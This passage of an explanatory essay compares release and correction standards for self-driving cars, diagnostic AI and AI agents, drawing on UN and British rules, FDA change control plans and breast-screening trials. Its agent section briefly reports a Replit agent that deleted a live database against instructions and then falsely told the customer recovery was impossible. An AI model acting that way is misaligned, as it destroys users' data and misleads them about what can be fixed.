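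The second reason is that a higher bar would depart from the UN rules and add requirements for companies that already have to meet them, which matters to a country that wants foreign developers to bring their cars. However, the UN rules require safety "at least" equal to a careful driver's, so a stricter country wouldn't contradict them. China's delegate told a UN working party that its regulation built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle rules. Britain could also add requirements. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects the UN rules to shape technical approval there, while British law adds its own authorisation and licensing.

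The strongest reason against a higher bar is the delay it would cause, since replacing average drivers with careful cars should already prevent crashes. The length of the delay would depend on the company. A fleet with Waymo's crash record might already clear a somewhat higher bar, and its delay would come mainly from having to prove that. A newer company might have to spend years improving its cars.

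A regulator could also begin with a moderate bar and raise it later. Some British respondents wanted the government to reassess the standard regularly as the technology develops. The European Transport Safety Council, commenting on draft EU rules, asked for standards that become stricter over time. This approach avoids holding back the first useful cars, but regulators would have to decide what happens to older cars that can't meet the new standard. Removing them would be a mistake if people went back to driving themselves and crashed more often than those cars did.

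### What happened to fleet-wide learning

When asked what would characterise a standard higher than careful and competent driving, some British respondents named continuous improvement through "sharing learning across the AV fleet", which is the advantage at the centre of the correctability argument. Others warned that because automated vehicles share software, they vary less than people and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

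The department listed fleet-wide learning among the traits that only automated vehicles have, but based none of its ten principles on it. It did write principles for two other such traits: staying within the limits of the car's authorisation and suiting the territory where it operates. It also considered principles on installing software updates and learning from incidents, but left both out because it could impose these duties as conditions of authorisation.

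Requirements for future improvement seem to belong in the conditions of authorisation, which can oblige the company to keep improving the car and give the regulator grounds to act if the company doesn't. A release test measures how well a car drives now, and a promise that the fleet will learn from its first collision doesn't help the person in that collision.

But a moderate release bar depends on those conditions being strict, and the department has yet to consult on the details of authorisation. Respondents asked what would happen when owners don't install a safety-critical update, or when a car becomes too old to receive one. Some wanted the safety principles to cover recalls and new authorisation after major changes. If the final conditions barely cover such cases, Britain will have accepted the lower bar without the duty to correct that makes it defensible.

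The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. Parliament has to approve the principles before they take effect, and the department expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two matching sets of rules. Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and accepts approvals granted by other members. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries including the United States, Canada and China, which must write it into their own law before it is binding. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain the difference in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, written for the law firm Bennett Jones.

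Regulation No. 185 can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News had expected the new rules, including this one, to enter into force in about a month.

Both sets of rules require a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but they leave much of that definition open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance that asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard and presumes no single approach is better. For cars that keep themselves in lane, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a demanding standard based on a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner.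 A manufacturer elsewhere might propose a much more ordinary driver as the benchmark. Since members accept one another's approvals, a company could have a reason to apply wherever the authority's standard is easiest to meet.

Carmakers dislike this vagueness too. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, told NHTSA that the benchmark "lacks objective measurement criteria". It preferred another principle in the draft, the absence of unreasonable risk, but that is hardly easier to measure. The group also objected to the draft's requirement that a system's driving "shall not cause collisions". Taken literally, this is the same standard as the Law Commissions' driver who never causes an accident, and it raises the same problem for a large fleet.

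The rules rely more on a *safety case* than on tests with a pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. A manufacturer might claim, for example, that its car always waits for a stopped school bus. It would then have to explain how the car recognises a bus in different traffic and weather, and support this with evidence from simulation, closed-track trials and driving on real roads. The manufacturer also needs an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life.

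A safety case can cover situations that no standard test includes. Its weakness is that the manufacturer writes it, and some British respondents worried about relying on companies' own arguments without enough independent scrutiny. A company can leave out a danger it never thought of, and its evidence for everything else may still look excellent.

That makes monitoring after release especially important. Sandhu and colleagues report that manufacturers must notify authorities promptly of critical events, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the conditions the system was designed for. Cars must carry a data recorder and allow someone to shut down the driving system remotely, after which it must stay off until it is authorised again. Manufacturers must therefore build in a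 way to withdraw a system quickly, even if their engineers are slow to repair it.

### Learning on the road

A self-driving system could in principle adjust its own weights while it drives, so that a car that narrowly missed a cyclist in the morning would behave differently by the afternoon. This would be the fastest way to correct the system, but nobody would have validated the new behaviour. If each car learned separately, the fleet would soon contain thousands of slightly different drivers, and a safety case for one would provide little evidence about the safety of the others.

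Sandhu and colleagues list a "prohibition on self-modifying AI" among the UN requirements, but in explaining it they say only that the framework assumes software won't learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time. If this is only an assumption, a manufacturer whose software does learn this way may have built something the rules don't cover, rather than broken them. Either way, the manufacturer would struggle to get such a system approved on a safety case written for a fixed version.

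A document on AI in regulated vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, states that retraining produces a new version, which needs fresh validation and assessment before a controlled update. At a UN meeting in 2022, the international carmakers' organisation, OICA, similarly agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval should itself need approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

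A company can still use one car's mistakes to improve the whole fleet, but it has to test each update before releasing it. This restriction is sensible because updates often break things that used to work, but it does slow correction. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that heavy documentation could freeze designs and delay companies that improve their systems continuously, and it asked for a way to adjust a car's operating conditions without full recertification. Regulators could address part of this concern by treating restrictions and extensions differently. A company should need almost no paperwork to take its fleet off freeways, but a good deal to let it drive on them.

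### Germany's "positive balance of risks"

In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. The commission held that authorities should license automated systems only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving, a standard it called a "positive balance of risks". It also held that if the balance is clearly positive, risks that engineers can't remove are no reason to keep the cars off the road.

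On its own, this is a lower bar than Britain's, because a system slightly safer than the average driver would pass. But the commission also put the protection of individuals ahead of purely utilitarian calculation and refused to let systems weigh potential victims against one another by age, sex or physical condition. It said that manufacturers and operators must keep observing the systems they have delivered and improve them where technically possible and reasonable.

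This last rule resembles the Hand formula, since a company's duty depends on what it can reasonably do. The commission was also more open than the UN framework to systems that learn while in use. It would allow them if they make driving safer and still meet the safety requirements for controlling the vehicle.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

Surveys find that the public wants far more safety than any of these regulators requires. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people and recorded what share accepted each of several levels of traffic risk, for self-driving cars and for human-driven ones. Based on curves fitted to the answers, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for the same share of people to accept them. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than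 today's.

The table puts these demands beside the official standards. It supposes that human drivers are involved in 100 deaths over some distance.

| Standard | Deaths over the same distance |
|---|---|
| Germany's positive balance of risks | Fewer than 100 |
| Careful and competent, if this only excludes drunk drivers | About 70 |
| As tolerable as human driving, in the 2019 survey | 20 to 25 |
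| The level half the survey's respondents hoped for | About 1 |

Waymo reports a reduction of roughly 80 percent in injury crashes. If the same reduction held for deaths, it would meet the survey's tolerable level but fall far short of what half the respondents hoped for.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for the causes of such demands through three preregistered studies with 4,566 people. They found two causes: people are more reluctant to rely on an algorithm than on a person, and most think they drive better than average. Both biases proved hard to shift, and they left people unwilling to adopt self-driving cars that weren't extremely safe.

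The second bias has a large effect even on drivers who reason well from it. A driver who believes they crash half as often as average will think that a car 40 percent safer than average is 20 percent more dangerous than driving themselves. Some of these drivers are right about their own risk. A minority of drunk and reckless people raise the average crash rate, so most drivers could well be safer than that average, though most can't be safer than the median driver. A sober, attentive person therefore has a fair reason to want more than "safer than average" before letting a car drive for them.

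That reason applies to a passenger's own choice, but a regulator also has to consider everyone else. A cyclist benefits when a self-driving car replaces a drunk driver, whatever careful drivers prefer for themselves. Regulators can let careful drivers keep driving without denying self-driving cars to others.

British research suggests that public support for a safety standard also depends on how well people understand it. The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three places, where participants had time to learn about the subject and discuss it. They moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than average driving. The consultancy DG Cities found, by contrast, that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support, although many of the people it surveyed didn't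 consider safety a priority. Some of the demand for a higher standard may come from people who think "careful and competent" means ordinary driving.

Several respondents to the department argued that the bar should be higher because the public forgives people more easily than machines. If they are right about the public, regulators should expect a strong reaction to the first serious crash and have good reason to explain the standard well beforehand. But the public's threshold isn't necessarily correct, because waiting for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers would lead to avoidable deaths in the meantime.

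### How people judge a machine's mistakes

Hidalgo and colleagues ran dozens of experiments for *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), in which some people read about a person's action and others read about a machine doing the same thing. In one scenario, a politician or an algorithm responding to a tsunami can either save half of a town's inhabitants for certain or try to save everyone, with a 50% chance of failure. When the attempt to save everyone failed, people judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician. Across the experiments, they tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by the results.

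Giving a machine no credit for good intentions makes sense, but the result of a single gamble is partly luck. Before anyone knew the outcome, the algorithm's choice was no better or worse than the politician's. A regulator who judged each crash by its result would penalize unavoidable collisions and overlook dangerous driving that happened to hurt nobody. The British principles help here because they focus on how the car drove.

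A bad result deserves a closer and more urgent investigation when a machine causes it, because every other copy may do the same thing in the same situation. This applies equally to near misses.

People may also distrust machines because they expect machines to repeat mistakes. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) tested this in an online experiment that paid participants for accurate judgements. Participants relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know. After seeing both make errors, they relied less on the algorithm, but this difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved. In seven preregistered studies, *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2023) found that many people assumed algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and that people chose algorithms more often when the researchers pointed out that algorithms can.

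These experiments suggest that people are more willing to use a machine after an error if they believe it can be corrected. The effect may be weaker for a car that has hit somebody, because the experiments involved advice and predictions, where a mistake does little harm. Those who argue for a higher bar instead treat correctability as a reason to be less tolerant of errors.

The extra trust is justified only if the machine has improved. A company could gain people's trust by advertising that its cars learn from every mile, even if its last update didn't fix the fault. Passengers and regulators would learn more from the failure rate per encounter after the update.

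## Approving and updating AI for medical diagnosis

A bus driver can see a driverless car pass a stopped school bus, but nobody notices when a diagnostic program overlooks a tumour on a scan and the patient goes home reassured. A diagnostic program can also make two opposite errors, missing a disease or raising a false alarm, and a doctor usually decides what to do with its answer. These differences make it harder to decide how good the program must be before release, and harder to correct it afterwards.

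### Missed cancers and false alarms

Suppose a breast-screening programme examines 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer. Its doctors find 75 percent of the cancers and recall 3 percent of the healthy women for more tests. An AI system would find 80 percent of the cancers but recall 4 percent of the healthy women. The detection rates are realistic. Germany's programme, with two readers per scan, found 70 to 72 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

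| | Doctors | AI system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 450 | 480 | 30 more |
| Cancers missed | 150 | 120 | 30 fewer |
| Healthy women recalled | 2,982 | 3,976 | 994 more |
| All errors | 3,132 | 4,096 | 964 more |

Whether the AI system is better than the doctors depends on how bad a false alarm is. Each extra cancer it finds comes with about 33 extra recalls, which can lead to weeks of anxiety and sometimes a needless biopsy. Many people would accept that trade for a cancer caught early, but it isn't obvious that it's worth it, and the answer would change if most of the extra cancers were slow-growing. Counting errors doesn't help, because the doctors make far fewer than the AI system, and a program that declared every woman healthy would make fewer than either, only 600.

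Most AI programs for breast screening give each scan a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a woman is recalled. Lowering it finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. A developer could therefore claim to beat doctors at finding cancer just by setting a low threshold. The claim is meaningful only if the developer also states the false-alarm rate, and a regulator setting a standard for approval should decide before the test how many more false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found. The same applies to corrections, since an update that catches previously missed cancers may only have lowered the threshold.

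### How long the truth takes

Follow-up tests reveal a false alarm within weeks, but a missed cancer may go unnoticed until the woman finds a lump a year later. Doctors call a cancer found between a clear screening and the next one an *interval cancer*, and studies typically count them for two years.

This delay makes it harder to find faults, which is the first part of correctability. Suppose a hospital that screens 20,000 women a year installs an update that lowers the share of cancers detected from 75 to 70 percent. It would miss about 36 of the year's 120 cancers instead of 30. But chance alone could easily move the usual 30 to between 21 and 39, so the hospital probably wouldn't notice the change, even after waiting two years for all the cancers to appear. By then it might be using a newer version. Developers also learn of false alarms much sooner than misses, so a developer who responds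 to complaints as they arrive could gradually make a program less sensitive.

Even a known interval cancer doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found no sign of cancer in 82 cases, even in hindsight, and judged the other 37 to be possible misses. Retraining a program on all 119 as missed cancers might lead it to flag normal tissue as cancer.

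Doctors also get slow feedback, and their problem is probably worse. A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year will miss seven or eight cancers and may never hear about most of them. A developer can pool outcomes from many hospitals. It can also test a new version in days by running it on scans from ten years ago, because it is now known which patients went on to develop cancer. Those scans come from older machines and can't show how doctors would have reacted to the program's advice, but they remove much of the disadvantage of slow feedback in judging whether an update reads images better than the last version.

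### The doctor in between

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of doctors working with AI and found that doctors sometimes catch a program's mistakes and are sometimes misled by them. In one randomised trial, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. In other studies, readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A hospital can therefore learn fairly little about what will happen to its patients by testing the program alone, so the standard for release has to apply to the doctor and the program together.

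Correction becomes slower too, because doctors need time to adjust to each update. Withdrawing the AI, which works well for driverless cars, may also get harder. In a Swedish trial, AI support cut the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44 percent. If a clinic reduced its staff to match and then switched the AI off, its remaining radiologists would have to do almost 80 percent more readings. The doctors might also be out of practice. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before it came into routine use and in 22.4 percent afterward. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop, but the possibility that doctors lost skill is a good reason for hospitals to keep some reading unassisted.

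### Locked and adaptive algorithms

A *locked* algorithm gives the same answer to the same scan until its maker installs a new version, while an *adaptive* one keeps changing as it learns from new patients. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), Babic and colleagues described what they called the update problem. A regulator can approve only the version it has examined, which delays improvements until another review, or approve an algorithm that keeps learning, which exposes patients to versions the regulator has never seen. They worried that a small update might lead an algorithm to treat two similar patients differently, and they wanted regulators to put more weight on continuous monitoring.

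An algorithm can become unsafe even if it is locked, because patients, scanners and treatments change. Sánchez describes a program that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that when they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who didn't, the program gave the higher score to the one who developed it only 63 percent of the time, where chance alone would give 50 percent.

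### What a change control plan must contain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some updates in advance. When a maker first applies to sell a device, it can include a *predetermined change control plan* that describes future updates. If FDA approves the plan, the maker can install those updates without applying again. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what they should contain, and the agency issued the current version in August 2025.

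A plan has three parts:

- *A description of the modifications.* The maker lists a limited number of specific changes. For each one, it states whether people or software will carry it out, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- *A modification protocol.* This covers how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result and install it. The maker has to fix the pass mark in advance and keep the test data away from the people training the model.
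- *An impact assessment.* The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

If an update fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record this and not install the update. FDA also wants each new version compared with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If each update could lower the detection rate by two percentage points, five updates could take a program from 80 to 70 percent without any of them failing a comparison with the previous version.

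FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices.

| Device | The maker may do this under its plan | The maker must apply again for this |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retrain it to give fewer false alarms, if detection stays within a set margin | Advertise that it can now predict a crisis before it starts |
| Skin-lesion program for doctors | Run it on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use images from a heat-sensing camera, or sell a version to patients |
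| Program that recommends ventilator settings | Retrain it for a group of patients at particular hospitals | Do the same retraining, but judge the result against a different standard from the one in the plan |

The monitor is a good model for other devices because its maker has to state the trade-off. The maker can reduce false alarms only if doing so doesn't cause too many missed emergencies.

The FDA will consider plans for adaptive software that installs its own updates, and suggests that makers limit how far it can change. This is more permissive than the UN rules for driverless cars, which are based on the assumption that a car's software doesn't learn on the road.

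In its advice, the FDA asks makers whether they will run past patients' data through the improved model and tell those patients if their result has changed in a way that matters. A better scan reader could recheck last year's 100,000 scans, whereas a better driverless car can't undo last year's collision. In the example above, rechecking might find 30 women with cancer who had been told they were healthy, but it would also mean recalling nearly a thousand healthy women who thought they had finished with screening.

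The plans only cover changes that makers anticipate, which limits their use for correcting faults. A maker can easily plan to add training data for a known weakness, but an unforeseen fault may need a repair that the plan doesn't list. The maker then has to determine whether the repair is significant enough to require a new application. If the maker ignores the plan, FDA can treat the device as illegal to sell.

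### Few plans, and some early recalls

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that public documents for 72 percent of the plans mentioned all the elements the researchers looked for. The researchers call the low uptake a missed opportunity and don't know what causes it. Makers of the other 751 devices can still install minor updates without a new application, but they have to go back to FDA for each change that could significantly affect safety, so the law makes these devices slower to correct than the technology would allow.

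The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most went through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The standard for release is therefore based on an older device, not directly on doctors' performance or patients' health.

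Recalls suggest that FDA authorisation lets some faults through. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6 percent, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Better testing before release might have caught those early faults. The other 94 percent of devices aren't necessarily sound, though, because a program that misses a few extra cancers a year could stay on the market much longer than one that fails to start.

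Regulators haven't settled how to look for faults of that kind. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, and Congress has told it to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor them. The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, would limit extra monitoring to devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. That would save effort, but predictability seems the wrong test. A locked scan reader is predictable in that it always gives the same scan the same score, but its misses can still go unnoticed for years. How long an error stays hidden would be a better guide to which devices need monitoring.

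### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence about what patients lose by waiting comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast screening in Sweden. Half of about 106,000 women had their scans read by two radiologists, as usual. For the other half, an AI program scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read each low-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan.

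*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
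| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This is close to an unambiguous improvement, because more cancers were found in the AI group, with almost the same false-alarm rate and much less work for radiologists.

The benefit to women's health is less clear. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance, though some reports announced it as a 12 percent fall. The true effect could be anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and they narrowly succeeded.

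Women were assigned at random to two groups of almost equal size, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up in the next two years. Some of the other 65 would presumably have appeared later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case the women had unnecessary treatment. The 80.5 percent figure includes both kinds as successes. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

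That makes the harm of delay hard to calculate, since nobody knows what fraction of deaths AI support would prevent. But a rough estimate is possible for Norway, which screens about 250,000 women a year. If the Swedish results carried over, each year without AI support would mean about 350 fewer cancers found at screening and perhaps 50 more interval cancers. The saving in radiologists' time is more certain, and it matters in countries with too few radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using AI.

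### The version after the trial

The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. The trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its final results came out in January 2026. By December 2024, the maker was already selling version 2.1 for use in clinics.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions on 117,709 Norwegian scans from 2009 to 2018. The table shows how many scans each version put in its highest-risk category.

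| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers that radiologists had found | 642 | 689 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 | 89 |
| 3,071 false alarms by radiologists | 774 | 963 |

The new version is clearly better on the usual overall measure of accuracy, but nearly all of the gain is on cancers that radiologists had found without help. Among the interval cancers, where a program could help most, the new version moved 23 into the highest category and 24 out of it. These 24 are negative flips, and both radiologists had also seen nothing wrong in 20 of them. The new version also agreed more often with the radiologists' false alarms.

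Version 2.1 would not necessarily do worse in practice. In a scheme like the Swedish one, scans with high scores go to a second radiologist, so rating more of the visible cancers as high-risk is useful. But hospitals can't assume that the results of a trial that took almost five years apply to the version they can buy today. A study like Larsen's is far cheaper than another trial, and hospitals could reasonably ask for one with every major update.

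### Microsoft's simulated patients

Evidence on harder diagnoses comes mostly from simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI models as if they were a panel of doctors. The panel questions a simulated patient, orders tests, tracks their cost and debates the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. General physicians got 36 percent right when they could look things up, and 22 percent when they couldn't. On more typical cases from an emergency department, the system got 80 percent right and the physicians got 47 percent.

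These differences are large, and the emergency cases show that the system isn't only good at diagnosing unusual cases. But the human baseline is weak for the hard cases, because the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas in a hospital specialists or teams would handle such patients.

A simulation also leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. A simulated patient doesn't forget a symptom, refuse a test or give up and go home. Cases published in journals have a known and usually interesting answer, whereas many people who see a doctor about a headache have nothing seriously wrong. A system that recognises rare diseases very well could still suspect them too often. If 1 headache patient in 1,000 had a certain rare disease and the system wrongly suspected it in 2 percent of the rest, it would raise about 20 false alarms for each real case. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic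 System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study also didn't establish what happens to patients afterwards. Microsoft has arranged research with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

The system gets much of its accuracy from language models supplied by other companies, and it did best with OpenAI's. Whenever a supplier replaced a model, a hospital using the system would in effect have a different diagnostic tool, and the company responsible for the system would not be the one that had retrained the model.

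### AI that acts without a doctor's signature

In MASAI at least one radiologist still read every scan. A few programmes rely less on specialists, and the precedent for them is software that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives its result without a specialist checking it. Before its main trial, the maker and the FDA agreed that it had to detect at least 85 percent of patients with the disease and correctly clear at least 82.5 percent of the others. Sánchez reports that it reached 87.2 and 90.7 percent in 900 people with diabetes. These fixed thresholds covered both missed cases and false alarms, and they didn't require the software to beat an eye specialist.

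Under a Utah pilot announced in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines, but not controlled drugs. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew prescriptions in that class by itself.

This resembles the supervised practice that new doctors go through, and it produces evidence from real patients. But by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a mistake would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2 percent, which could still mean 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. That might be acceptable when a doctor has already chosen the drug, particularly if the usual alternative is that some patients run out of their tablets, but the evidence would be far too weak for diagnosing chest pain. A scheme like this also needs a rule about updates, because 250 good renewals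 by one version are only partial evidence about the next.

The FDA has been slower to authorise devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. As of June 2026 it didn't appear to have authorised any, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March it gave one such product for patients, made by RecovryAI, a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but isn't an approval. Some people want to regulate these systems more like health care providers than like devices. A licence suits a system that does many things, since nobody can test every use in advance. But medical licensing relies on doctors staying roughly the same from year to year after they pass the exam.

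### Compared with a doctor, or with no doctor?

People who want AI in clinics sooner compare it with the care patients actually get. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. If AI prevented even 1 percent of that harm, a year's delay would mean almost 8,000 more people killed or permanently disabled. Many patients also can't see a doctor in time, let alone a specialist. Dominic King, who runs health care at Microsoft AI, says the biggest problem in the field is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply. On this view, it is perverse to hold back a system because it is worse than a specialist the patient would never have seen.

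People on the other side want the kind of evidence regulators require for a new drug. They can point to the GPT-4 trial, in which a model that scored 92 percent on its own barely helped the doctors who used it. Sánchez concludes that accuracy alone can't establish a benefit and that researchers should measure how clinicians perform with and without AI. Nobody has shown that AI would prevent 1 percent, or any other share, of the harm from misdiagnosis.

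The argument that an AI system is better than no care is strong where patients would otherwise get none, but it is easy to misuse. In a region with no screening, a program that found 70 percent of cancers would find 420 of the 600 in the earlier example. If it had a 4 percent false-alarm rate, it would also send nearly 4,000 healthy women for biopsies and further scans, and a region with no radiologists may have nobody to do them. A system approved because it is better than no care may also end up in a city hospital because it is cheaper than a radiologist. Approval on those grounds should therefore be limited to places where patients would otherwise go without care.

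The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a drug stays the same molecule after its trial, while Transpara changed before the results of its trial, MASAI, were published. Requiring a new trial like MASAI for every update would leave hospitals with software that was always five years old. It makes more sense to run a full trial of each new way of using AI, such as letting it decide which scans need a second reader, and then test later versions on stored scans.

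Some of the trial evidence can be gathered without delaying adoption. Hospitals rarely all adopt a new system on the same day, because they have to train staff and connect computers. If a health service drew lots to decide which hospitals went first, it could compare those hospitals with the ones still waiting, and patients would on average get the system no later than they otherwise would.

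## Deciding when AI agents may act on their own

Companies that let AI agents write code, move files or refund customers have to decide what an agent may do alone. They have no figure comparable to road deaths per mile, which regulators can count, or missed cancers per scan, which hospitals can eventually count. Some of the rules companies have written for agents are stricter than the ones their own staff follow.

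### Why software work has no settled human baseline

An agent might rename a file in one task and move a bank's customer records in the next, so an error rate averaged over both is a poor guide to either. Software teams have one rough measure, the *change failure rate*, which is the share of their code changes that cause a failure once live. A company could use it to compare agents with engineers, but the comparison would favour the agents if the engineers kept the hard changes for themselves. The rate also counts a misspelt button label and a lost database as one failure each.

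That second problem is serious because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A company could run an agent for a year, see only harmless failures and still know very little about the catastrophic ones.

People make catastrophic mistakes too. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted a live database. The company's backups weren't working, and it lost about six hours of its users' data. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose product writes and runs software for customers, also deleted a live database, despite instructions forbidding it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several cases where agents that had done well in internal tests failed in use. The customer was able to restore the data,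 although the agent's messages had said he couldn't.

The human mistake did more lasting damage, mainly because of the backups. Replit responded by separating its customers' test databases from their live ones. That correction reached every customer and didn't require retraining the model. It would also have protected them from a careless engineer.

### How errors add up

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent takes *n* steps and gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting them all right is *p*ⁿ. At 99.9 percent per step, an agent would complete 500 steps without an error only about 61 percent of the time.

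| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

To finish 99 percent of its 500-step tasks without an error, the agent could make only about one error in 50,000 steps.

Real errors aren't independent, though. They tend to cluster in hard tasks, which can help or hurt. Suppose an agent never fails on nine tasks in ten, and fails on 1 percent of steps in the tenth. It still averages 99.9 percent reliability per step, but it completes about 90 percent of 500-step tasks without an error, compared with 61 percent if errors were independent. Agents also notice some of their mistakes, for example when a program they have just changed stops working. An agent that repaired nine errors in ten before they did any harm would do about as well as one with 99.99 percent reliability per step.

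On the other hand, an agent that mistakes the live database for the test copy at step 20 may act on that mistake at every later step. Reviewers' errors can also be correlated. Two independent reviewers who each miss one error in ten will both miss only one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model may well miss the same errors.

The 61 percent figure is therefore a warning about long tasks, not a forecast. The same arithmetic applies to an engineer with 500 things to do, who copes by going back and fixing mistakes. A fair comparison would be between finished jobs, including anything the agent or the engineer broke and didn't repair.

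### Measuring reliability apart from average success

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times to see whether agents got the same result each time. For a task that an agent completes in a fraction *p* of its runs, their consistency score is

(2*p* − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the other half scores 1. An agent that completes every task half the time scores 0. Both have an average success rate of 50 percent, but an employer could give the first agent the tasks it can do, and couldn't leave the second one alone with anything.

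The first agent is also much easier to correct, because engineers can reproduce its failures whenever they like. If a fault appears in only one run in 20, they need about 60 clean runs after a repair (by the rule of three) before they can be fairly sure it has become any rarer.

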